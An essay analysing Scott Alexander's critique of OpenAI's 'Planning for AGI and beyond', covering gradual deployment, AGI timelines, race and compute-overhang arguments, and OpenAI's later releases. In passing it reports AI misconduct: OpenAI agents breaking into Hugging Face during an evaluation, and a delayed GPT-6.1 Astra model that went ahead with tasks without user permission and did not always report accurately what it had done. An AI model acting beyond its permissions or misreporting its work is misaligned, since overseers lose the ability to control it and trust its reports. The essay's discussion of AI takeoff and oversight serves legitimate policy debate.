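# Scott Alexander's critique of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"

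## What Altman's statement said and how Alexander answered it

Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) criticises a statement of the same name by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The statement, published on 24 February 2023, a few days before the essay, set out how OpenAI planned to safely build AI smarter than people. Alexander thinks the statement is very good, but objects that Altman neither apologises for what the company has done so far nor plans to stop doing it, and promises only to get everything right "at some indefinite point when they decide AI is a threat". To illustrate the objection, he opens the essay by imagining that ExxonMobil has published a similar statement about climate change.

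Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Many of his readers are rationalists, who gather on the forum LessWrong, or effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have their own EA Forum. These overlapping communities were early to address the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It later took on investors because, as Altman explains in a footnote, it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit.

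Altman defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while Alexander uses the term for human-level AI, a slightly lower bar. Both also use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, and "alignment research" to mean work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend and value. Daniel Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, suggested dropping the term AGI and saying what one means instead, since the chatbots of the day still had fundamental limitations.

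### The statement

Altman begins by saying that AGI could bring abundance and new science, but also misuse, terrible accidents and social disruption. Because the upside is so great, he thinks stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. OpenAI then lists three principles: AGI should help humanity flourish; its benefits, access to it and its governance should be widely and fairly shared; and humanity has to get through massive risks. To do that, OpenAI proposes releasing weaker versions first, so that as little as possible depends on getting something right the first time.

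Most of the rest of the statement concerns the short term, mainly gradual deployment. OpenAI plans to release successively stronger systems and learn from each. Altman expects this to give people and governments time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. He adds that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes it difficult to plan without real-world experience. He also wants more people to use AI because he thinks wide access leads to better research and less concentrated power. His firmest statement about danger responds to people in the field who think the risks of AGI are fictitious. He would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential", meaning risks to humanity's survival or future. If releases came to do more harm than good, for instance by contributing to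 an unsafe race, OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

The second short-term task is to make models more aligned and steerable. Altman wants society to agree on very wide limits on how people may use AI, with individual users free to adjust its behaviour within them. OpenAI would use AI to help humans check the work of more complex models, and later to come up with new alignment techniques. He calls it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, though he wants the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. The third task is a global conversation about how to govern these systems and share their benefits and access to them.

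Altman next describes the company's own structure as a safeguard. The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's earlier Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. A cap on investors' returns is supposed to weaken the temptation to release something catastrophic for profit, and a nonprofit board can override the commercial side. (Longterm Wiki's copy of *Planning for AGI and Beyond* includes a note, added by OpenAI on 28 October 2025, that this information was out of date.) Altman also thinks it is important for companies like his to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and for governments to have insight into the largest training runs. He writes that at some point it may be important to get independent review before training starts, and for the leading developers to limit how fast the computing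 power used for new models grows. Nearly all of these points about outside checks are opinions about what matters. On audits, OpenAI commits only to saying more later in the year.

Altman expects progress to continue past the first AGI. He says a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. He thinks a slow transition from the first AGI to much stronger systems (a "slow takeoff") would be easier to make safe, and that AGI developers will probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) still want an international body that could slow frontier development when needed.

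In a footnote to the statement, included in the Alignment Forum's copy, *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Altman writes that many at OpenAI think the safest combination is AGI soon and a slow takeoff. One reason is that an early start leaves a smaller compute overhang, meaning less unused computing power that a new method could suddenly exploit. In another footnote, he says OpenAI was wrong to think it should release everything, and now thinks it should work out how to share access safely.

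In the acknowledgments, which appear in the same copy, Altman thanks ten people by name, along with OpenAI's own team, for reviewing drafts. Some were not strictly outsiders, since Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, and Kevin Scott and Brad Smith were executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares came from the AI safety world. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, and Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. The other four were Allan Dafoe, Holden Karnofsky, Jack Clark and Brian Chesky.

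Nate Soares reviewed a draft of the statement, and his *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) prints his notes next to the draft and final wording. The draft described AGI as an amplifier "of human will", which Altman changed to "of humanity" after Soares expressed qualms. The draft also proposed gradual deployment as a way to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. Soares did not think it would help with that, and Altman softened the verb to "minimize". Soares warned that capabilities tend to run far ahead of alignment, and Altman added a sentence about the ratio of the two. Altman also removed the draft's definition of "aligned" as reliably following users' intentions. Soares thought Altman had reworded sentences to accommodate more views, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on the important disagreements.

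### Early 2023

The statement came out during a rush of commercial activity in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing, built with OpenAI's technology, and users soon shared conversations in which it had produced threats. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reported in *AI #2*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, that in the week of Alexander's post OpenAI also began selling software developers access to ChatGPT, at a price 90% lower because of cost reductions since December. Elon Musk was meanwhile trying to found a rival company.

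Alexander's readers had a second reason to be wary of statements that sounded good. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was among the largest donors to effective altruism, had collapsed in November 2022 amid revelations of fraud. Alexander had liked many of the people at FTX.

Alexander's post was out by 1 March, when the writer Erik Hoel recommended it on Twitter as "skeptical (but hopeful)". In it, Alexander complained about OpenAI's speed and expected the company to announce its next model, GPT-4, "in a few months". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, about two weeks after Hoel's recommendation.

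### The post, section by section

After the ExxonMobil opening, Alexander concedes that a promise to be careful later is more believable from an AI company than from an oil company. There are real arguments for moving fast now and slowing down afterwards, and he spends much of the post trying to find and test them.

Alexander first gives the case against OpenAI as "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, would put it. A defender of the company might reply that every half degree of global warming does harm, whereas AI is harmless until it reaches some particular level, so amusing chatbots are no reason to worry. The doomers answer that the chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they speed up progress and so leave less time before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander illustrates this with Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose forecasters had expected superintelligence around 2043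 but a year later, when he was writing, expected it in 2031. Taken at face value, the change cut the time alignment researchers had from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspects that the forecasters overreacted.

Alexander next takes up OpenAI's defence that people prepare better when they have real systems to study. He replies that anyone who meant this would wait after each release until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could. Since OpenAI does not wait, he suggests three better reasons it might have: that a developer in the lead should save its caution for the end, that research now prevents a sudden jump later, and that the world needs an early scare. He doubts that any of them works. He writes that he has not asked OpenAI and is guessing from debates he has heard.

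In the third section, Alexander bitterly considers whether OpenAI is an ordinary corporation that publishes pleasant statements to defuse criticism. He quotes the writer Brian Chau, who suggests that warning that your own products are dangerous is a clever way to advertise them. He recalls that alignment people in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, and he holds OpenAI responsible for starting one. He then discusses FTX and his own record of trusting likeable people who had good intentions and ran aggressive companies. He says he hates the conclusion and is trying to resist it.

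In the last section, Alexander says the sensible response is to thank OpenAI, help it turn its words into firm commitments, and hold it to them. He asks who would decide when the Charter's clause applies, and leaves himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything came of it. He thinks the passage on audits may refer to ARC Evals, a new project for testing whether AI models are safe. He also speculates that the embarrassment over Bing had made OpenAI more willing to listen to safety researchers, though he calls this total guesswork. He ends by describing the statement as a commitment to go from "safety laggard to safety model".

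One reader on Astral Codex Ten found this ending baffling because everything before it seemed to suggest that the statement was worthless. The objection has some force, but the last section is mainly advice about what to do once someone has made a promise, and people can press a company to keep its word while doubting that it will. Alexander makes this point when he adds that nobody has to like OpenAI or stop preparing for betrayal. His hopeful last lines are harder to reconcile with the rest, because in them he does seem to predict that the company will change.

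Alexander quotes Altman's statement in three places. The first quotation joins part of the third principle to the paragraphs on gradual deployment. The second is the opening of the passage on structure, ending before the profit cap and the nonprofit's powers, and he follows it with the full text of the Charter clause. The third is the paragraph on audits, without its last sentence, which is about governments. He builds his arguments around these passages and does not address the rest, which covers steerable models, the global conversation, the link between safety and capability, and the whole long-term part.

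Alexander's post omits two passages that suggest his main claim, that all of OpenAI's caution lies in the future, is not quite right. Altman writes in the present tense that OpenAI is becoming more cautious as its systems approach AGI, and he admits a past mistake in the footnote on openness. Neither passage does much damage to Alexander's case. The mistake was about releasing too freely, not about the pace of research, and Altman supports "increasingly cautious" with no example of anything OpenAI had delayed or declined to build. The post also omits the sentence that would have helped Alexander most, in which Altman says that the balance of benefits and harms could shift "at some point" without indicating how anyone would know. Mowshowitz read the statement for himself and reached much the same view as Alexander, that it was a step forward but its central plan was to continue at full speed.

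Alexander's more important omission is the footnote on short timelines. A reader on Astral Codex Ten was surprised that Alexander had offered to supply OpenAI's reasoning on short timelines, and quoted the footnote to show that Altman had already given the argument about computing power. Another reader had planned to defend OpenAI by saying it might not believe in existential risk at all, but gave up the defence after rereading the statement and finding the sentence about operating as if the risks were existential.

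### Where readers debated it

The largest discussion took place in the comments under the post. Opinions were mixed, and many commenters rejected the premise that AI could threaten humanity.

On 11 March a LessWrong user called Akash posted excerpts on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The LessWrong copy appears to have drawn no comments. On the EA Forum, Geoffrey Miller, Nick Laing, a user called Robin and Minh Nguyen replied between 12 and 22 March to Akash (2023), in *[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*. All four sided with Alexander or went further than he had. They were a small, self-selected group from a community already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that he was right.

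The long LessWrong thread was about Altman's statement and began before Alexander published his post, so its comments respond to OpenAI and bear on his critique only indirectly. One commenter was glad that the head of an AI company had put his worldview in writing, including the risk of extinction, but still thought that these were in some sense "cheap words". The comment also appears with the Alignment Forum's copy of *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

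## Whether releasing AI step by step gives the world time to prepare

### The ExxonMobil comparison

Alexander's post opens with a comparison in which ExxonMobil has talked to the leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist who reads this likes the attention at first, but then wonders whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which climate change becomes a threat and, if there is, how anyone knows it hasn't passed. Even honest executives might keep waiting for final proof that never comes, because they can keep pumping oil until then.

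Alexander himself acknowledges that each half degree of warming does some harm, while AI may do none until it reaches a certain level. He concedes that GPT-3 hurt nobody and that GPT-4 probably would not either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten went further and called the comparison bad, arguing that if AI research is dangerous only in the future, it is sensible to carry on now and be careful later. The commenter also thought OpenAI had a clear reason to change, because its research would one day be dangerous and the company would probably notice.

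An EA Forum commenter who liked the comparison responded to this kind of optimism by arguing that oil companies' environmental pledges cannot be trusted even for a few years when expected profits rise, and that expensive investments that seem to back up the pledges are no guarantee. The commenter gave the example of BP, whose chief executive, Bernard Looney, had defended a reversal by saying that people now talked more about energy security and affordability.

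The reply points to a real weakness in the optimistic view, because the capabilities that make AI profitable also make it dangerous. A model that can do a scientist's work is worth far more than an amusing chatbot and could do far more damage, so OpenAI would have more reason to slow down but also more reason to continue. The optimist is right that people at OpenAI would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, whereas oil executives don't expect to die from another half degree of warming. That helps only if people at OpenAI recognise the danger in time, which the environmentalist doubted.

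Another commenter thought the comparison was too kind to OpenAI. The commenter argued that cutting carbon emissions means rebuilding the industrial world's energy and transport systems, while nobody would ever build AGI if a couple of thousand specialists stopped working on it, and all of them could easily find other interesting work. The commenter understates how hard stopping would be, since those specialists work for rival companies in several countries.

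### How much time OpenAI burned

Alexander's own reply, that harmless chatbots burn timeline, does not depend on anyone's motives. Even the commenter who called the comparison bad conceded it.

Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten cites Metaculus forecasts in which the expected date of superintelligence moved from 2043 to 2031 in a single year. The change cut the time alignment researchers could expect to have from twenty years to eight, a loss of three fifths, though Alexander suspected an "over-update".

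A change in the expected date of AGI doesn't show how much OpenAI has sped up AI. The date may move closer because progress is accelerating, or because forecasters learn that AGI was already closer than they thought. In the second case, no company has reduced the time left to prepare. Where progress is accelerating, other companies are responsible for part of it.

Alexander had described the problem a year earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), which discussed a Metaculus question about "weakly general AI", a single system that could, for example, pass a Turing test, score well on a college entrance exam and play video games. The forecast had hovered around the 2040s for about a year and then fell to 2033 in a week. The fall coincided with three developments, only one of them from OpenAI: its image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla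 paper, which suggested that everyone had been training AI inefficiently. Alexander had seen four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade, and he wondered whether the forecasters, many of them LessWrong readers, were catching one another's panic.

Readers of Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted that the same forecast had earlier moved in the other direction, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. One of them counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month before, so newcomers who expected AI sooner may have moved the figure without anyone changing their mind. In a later LessWrong discussion, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a commenter placed the start of the steep fall around December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, and could not think of an event that explained it.

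Alexander suspected that forecasters had over-updated, and he turned out to be right about Metaculus's question on weakly general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the expected date as January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier. The question was still open after January 2026. That does not mean AI was progressing slowly, since the question requires an odd mix of skills, including fully exploring the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. If forecasters tend to guess too late, part of each shift towards an earlier date corrects that error.

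In 2026, Metaculus forecasters predicted weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligence 28 months later. Together, these forecasts imply superintelligence around January 2030, about a year earlier than the date Alexander quoted. This estimate is very rough. Forecasters' range for the gap alone was eight months to almost ten years, and on a separate question with a stricter definition, they predicted the first general AI in November 2030, after the implied date for superintelligence. The forecast for weakly general AI has also become much steadier. In autumn 2025, the forecast on the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027, so it moved by only about six weeks during a year of rapid progress.

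One of Alexander's readers doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months, but did not explain the estimate. If superintelligence were due in 2031 with OpenAI and in 2032 without it, the company would have cut preparation from nine years to eight, which is much less serious than cutting it from twenty. Another reader thought even a year was too high an estimate, because the speed of hardware sets the pace in the long run, and that depends more on chipmakers such as Nvidia. The true figure can't be known. The low estimates leave out money, however. A third reader worried that since ChatGPT and Bing, everyone could see bigger profits in building a better AI. If so, the releases shortened the time to prepare, although Altman's statement presents releases as the careful option.

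### The argument for gradual deployment

Altman never sets the argument out formally, but in his statement it goes roughly like this:

1. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so nobody can plan for AGI from theory alone.
2. People therefore have to learn from real use, and they should do it while systems are weak and mistakes are cheap.
3. Powerful AI will make the whole world change faster, and societies adjust better to a series of small changes than to one large one.
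4. Developers should therefore release successively stronger systems and learn from each.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that lessons learned from a weak system will hold for a stronger one and that releases will come far enough apart for people to use what they learn.

Alexander objects that OpenAI does not wait after each release until society has fully adapted and alignment researchers have learned everything they can. He grants that the company is gradual in that it does not do years of research in secret and then release the results all at once. But he thinks many plans would be better than either secret research followed by a sudden release or moving at full speed.

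Alexander is right that the argument for gradual release does not justify full speed. A company could reach AGI through fifty releases instead of five and still get there in the same year. Smaller steps do help, because people find out earlier what is coming. But Altman promises institutions time to understand, adapt and regulate, and they get more time only if someone slows down. Near the end of the statement, he says that slowing down may be important to give society time to adapt, even if alignment does not require it. But he reserves this for "critical junctures", while Alexander wants a slowdown after every release.

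### How long to wait

Alexander's standard is too strict if taken literally. One commenter pointed out that society has not fully adapted to sugar, processed food, social media or cars, and asked why AI should have to meet a standard that nothing else has met. The condition about researchers is no easier to meet. An AI safety researcher wrote in the same comments that nobody yet understood the insides of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so Alexander's rule would still prevent the release of its successor.

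Altman and Pachocki use cars to make the opposite point, saying that cars became broadly beneficial because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts, traffic laws, drivers' licences and crash testing. People were already driving while all of this happened, which suggests that societies can adapt to a technology while using it. But the process was slow. American law did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, and cars did not become much more powerful every few months during that time.

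Alexander's schedule has another gap, because it covers only releases. If OpenAI waited two years between releases but kept training new models, it would still shorten the time left before AGI, and the next release would be a bigger jump, which gradual deployment is supposed to prevent. A waiting rule therefore has to cover development as well.

A workable rule would set specific requirements that a developer could meet before society had fully adapted. Before training a much stronger system, a developer might have to explain the serious failures of the last one and give outside researchers a fixed period to study it. Before release, the new system would have to do at least as well as the old one on safety tests, with someone outside the company checking the results. Meeting these requirements wouldn't show that society had finished adapting, but everyone could see whether the developer had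 waited. The obvious drawback is that competitors might not wait.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares doubts that experience with weak systems will prepare people for stronger ones, and longer gaps between releases would not address his objection. In his published comments on Altman's draft, he wrote that he did not think continuous deployment "really smooths out the sharp changes" he expects. In his view, AI may improve very suddenly at some point, regardless of how many chatbots people have used by then. He also thought the policy looked like a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

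Soares would still have welcomed a pause. He thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, alignment researchers would have many years of work to catch up on, much of it aimed at understanding how existing models work inside. So he agrees with Alexander that time is valuable, but does not think releasing products is the way to gain it.

After reading these comments, Altman softened "avoid" to "minimize" and removed the draft's claim that a gradual transition would let OpenAI "learn as much as we can from our deployments". Soares had replied to that claim that researchers could also learn from the systems they had by studying how they work. Altman did not change the sentences about a gradual transition being better and about giving institutions time, despite Soares's scepticism.

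OpenAI's statement partly supports Soares. Altman writes that even if the transition to much stronger AI starts slowly, he expects it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, people would have the least time to prepare between systems when they most needed it.

### What OpenAI has said and done since

OpenAI later answered objections like Soares's more directly. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would leap from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers should practice by treating current systems with more caution than they seem to need, which OpenAI says is why it initially withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It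 also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If risks grow too large, OpenAI may restrict a model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, arguing that the GPT-2 release was already iterative. OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. This was closer to what Alexander wanted than most of what the company has done since. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, he calls the strategy one of the company's best decisions and says the whole industry has adopted it.

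*Our principles* also comes surprisingly close to Alexander's position. Altman writes that society needs to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI, and that this "requires time". He expects periods when developers and governments will have to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before going further. "Sufficiently" is a more realistic standard than Alexander's "fully", but Altman does not say how long such a period might last or who would decide when it ends.

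OpenAI has not slowed its releases. Less than four months separated ChatGPT from GPT-4, a gap Alexander thought far too short. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. These were smaller steps than the one to GPT-4, so the company could fairly call them gradual, but outsiders had only a month to study GPT-5.1 before GPT-5.2 replaced it.

In 2026 outside pressure and safety problems did begin to affect the schedule. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer. OpenAI complied, according to *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026). The staggered release, which was the government's idea, gave officials some time to look at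 the model.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that were guiding the pace of development itself. The reasons it gave were that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and that early evidence suggested a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The break-in happened during an evaluation, before any release, so a rule about releases alone would not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, therefore starts with containing models during research and monitoring them during internal use.

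The clearest case of waiting came at the end of September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, adds that OpenAI had planned the release for October and that the model did not always report accurately what it had done. The decision came during a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures caught up, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

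OpenAI cancelled a planned release because the new model was less safe than the old one. A workable rule for when to wait would include that condition. But OpenAI based its decision on the model's safety, not on whether the world had adapted to the previous model. By November the public was using GPT-6.2 Astra.

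## Whether moving fast now could buy time later

OpenAI moved quickly for years and then, in 2026, began to hold models back. A defender of the company could call this the right order, because delay does more good once AI is close to being dangerous. Alexander reconstructs three arguments of this kind on OpenAI's behalf.

### Three arguments for speed

The race argument in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post is about when a leading developer should use up its lead:

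1. Alignment researchers learn more from strong AIs than from weak ones. Studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have taught them nothing useful, and today's chatbots can't show them how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons.
2. "The good people", by which people who argue this way usually mean themselves, are ahead of "the bad people" (Mark Zuckerberg, China or both) by perhaps two years.
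3. The good people can therefore slow down for two years in total before the others catch up and set the pace.
4. Two extra years of research just before dangerous AI arrives would be worth more than two extra years now.
5. So the good people should go at full speed now and slow down in five to ten years.

The compute argument is about the period after AI first overtakes humans. Alexander uses IQ as a rough scale:

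1. People can probably deal with an AI of IQ 200, but perhaps not with one of IQ 1000.
2. A long gap between the two would help. Researchers could study dangerous AIs while they were still manageable, and those AIs might do some of the alignment research themselves.
3. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, later progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
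4. If they don't, an IQ 200 AI could find those improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 before anyone noticed.
5. So researchers should do a lot of AI research now.

The fire alarm argument is about politics:

1. At some point an AI will do something really frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and everyone will agree that AI is dangerous.
2. Governments and companies will then respond together. Laboratories might agree to stop racing, or many more brilliant people might take up alignment research.
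3. This would do far more good five years before the worst dangers than five months before them.
4. Moving fast now may lengthen the time between the first scare and the worst dangers.
5. So developers should move fast now.

Alexander's only support for the fourth premise of the fire alarm argument is that the race and compute arguments might be right. If both fail, the fire alarm argument fails too.

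### Altman's own version

Alexander did not need to guess at the compute argument, because Altman gives a version of it in his footnote on short timelines. Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's page has only a note marker in the main text, whereas LessWrong's copy also prints the footnote as an ordinary paragraph. That may be why LessWrong readers argued about the footnote at length while Alexander, who quotes only from the main text, did not discuss it.

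Altman's footnote also gives a reason that Alexander leaves out: shorter timelines seem "more amenable to coordination". Two LessWrong writers who tried to make the best case for OpenAI's view argued that in 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI could be very dangerous. If AGI took decades, there might be more developers, some of them Chinese, and they might be less cautious. The two writers admitted that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer still, but claimed that a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came soon. One of their readers objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so a company can choose to hurry but can only hope that the takeoff will be slow.

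A reader of *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* was puzzled that Altman had called short timelines "safer" rather than "better". Many people want AGI soon for its benefits, but those benefits would not make short timelines safe. The reader's best guess was that Altman feared China would overtake the United States if AGI took too long.

### When speed would pay

Alexander thinks moving fast now is worthwhile only under three conditions, and he is sceptical of all three. First, it must produce extra time later, so a company that hurries to gain a lead must get it and keep it. Second, a little time later must be worth a lot of time now. Third, companies must use their lead for safety rather than to release lucrative products, and governments must not ignore a crisis or make it worse.

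A simple calculation, which is not Alexander's, illustrates how the conditions fit together. Suppose that moving fast loses T years now and gains g years later, that each later year is worth w early ones, and that the plan succeeds with probability p. Speed then pays on average only if

p × w × g > T

With g = 2, w = 3 and p = 0.5, the expected gain is worth three early years. That is enough if OpenAI's speed loses one year, the most that one of Alexander's readers would believe, but far too little if it loses twelve, the whole shift in the Metaculus forecast. People who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about OpenAI just because they disagree about how much time its speed has lost.

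Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers of Altman's draft, had done similar arithmetic in a comment on LessWrong. In his example, the world loses one year now and gets half of it back later. The trade breaks even when later years are worth twice as much as years now. This assumes the plan is certain to work. If it has only an even chance, later years have to be worth four times as much.

Christiano thought they might well be. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe. But he still thought AI progress had probably gone from good to harmful around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. The alignment researchers Alexander had talked to held a similar view. Existing AIs already gave them plenty to work on, and one said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting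 on.

### Whether anyone can keep a lead

Alexander's evidence against the race argument is that leads in AI have not lasted. He writes that DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead in 2008 and that OpenAI has since caught up. The date is wrong, since DeepMind was founded in 2010. One reader doubted that DeepMind had ever thought it was establishing a lead, and another believed it was still five to ten years ahead of everyone else. If informed people could disagree that much about who was ahead, a developer would have trouble knowing how much of a lead it had to use up.

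He also says that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI "came out with GPT". If he means GPT-3, he understates OpenAI's lead. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind described a comparable model called Gopher in December 2021, and Facebook's parent company Meta released one in May 2022. He is right about image generators. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were available to the public by the end of August. So OpenAI sometimes led by more than a year, but the race argument requires a lead that lasts five or ten years.

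By late 2026 nobody had a lead like that. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, ranked a Google model first, and in November it ranked an OpenAI model second. The best Chinese models were some months behind. The gap may be larger than public rankings show. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. But it is hard to use a hidden lead for a coordinated slowdown, since rivals don't know whether they are behind.

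Releasing models also helps rivals catch up. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official saying the US government considers distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, the main reason Chinese models have closed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, a company that releases its best models quickly loses part of the lead it is supposed to be saving.

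One of Alexander's readers objected to his claim that OpenAI had moved everyone forward "for no reason". The reader argued that because OpenAI had not published its code, its rivals must have caught up by themselves, and a pause would have changed nothing. But competitors can learn that a method works and that customers will pay for it without seeing the code.

OpenAI thought its timing mattered. In the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, it discussed "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring AGI sooner. This was one of the reasons it spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch. It also asked expert forecasters how different release plans would affect the race, and they predicted that waiting a further six months would slow it. OpenAI had therefore been more careful than Alexander realised,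 but it launched GPT-4 without the further delay. Microsoft had by then been running an early version of the model in Bing for five weeks.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a weaker argument for racing that does not depend on having a lead. Many groups are close to the frontier and would carry on if OpenAI stopped, the commenter argued, so at least one developer that cares about alignment should keep up with them. The evidence that leads are short supports this argument, if anything. But keeping up offers much less than leading, because a developer that is level with its rivals has no spare years to give alignment researchers at the end. It could still do safety research on powerful models and press for common rules, but it could not slow down alone without falling behind.

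Every developer can also make this argument sincerely. Another reader compared it with the American atomic bomb programme, which began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany turned out to be far from building one, and the United States used its bombs on Japan.

### What a compute overhang is

Altman does not define "compute overhang" in his footnote, and LessWrong readers disagreed about what he meant. One commenter thought he had it backwards, because if AGI comes very soon, companies will not yet have bought all the computing power they could afford, which leaves plenty for a sudden jump. Another replied that Altman must be thinking of a delay. If people stopped working on AGI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter accepted this but said it was an argument against stopping research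 and starting again, and did not apply in the same way if AGI takes ten years because the research is difficult.

The same commenter also suggested a meaning closer to Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*: the gap between the computing power used to build the first AGI and the much smaller amount that a better design would need. Alexander's compute argument is about this gap. The commenter thought short timelines would obviously narrow it, but they seem at least as likely to widen it, because an AGI built early with crude algorithms would have the most room to improve them. To close the gap, researchers would have to find the better algorithms before anyone built AGI. More research now helps, but it also brings AGI closer.

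### Altman's chips

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter suspected that Altman's reasoning was a rationalisation of what he wanted to do anyway. Others came to share this suspicion in February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, published on the EA Forum soon after the report, argued that the plan contradicted his footnote, because if a shortage of chips would keep takeoff slow, making far more of them would speed it up. Even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

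Alexander agreed in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* (2024), writing that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument felt betrayed. He thought OpenAI cared about safety as long as safety did not get in the way of scaling up AI as fast as possible.

On the EA Forum, one reader suggested that special chips could give OpenAI a bigger lead at the decisive moment, which would replace the compute argument with the race argument. Another replied that the plan seemed to be to build more factories around the world, with no special chips for OpenAI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, a defender argued that the plan made a slow takeoff more likely. An opponent answered that speeding up progress now would stretch out the takeoff only if the date of superintelligence were fixed, and that more chips would bring that date forward too.

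The opponent had the better argument, because the point of avoiding an overhang was to make AI improve slowly after AGI, and a huge new chip industry would make that harder. Altman could say that chips create no overhang if companies use them as soon as they are made, but this is true only under the narrowest definition of an overhang.

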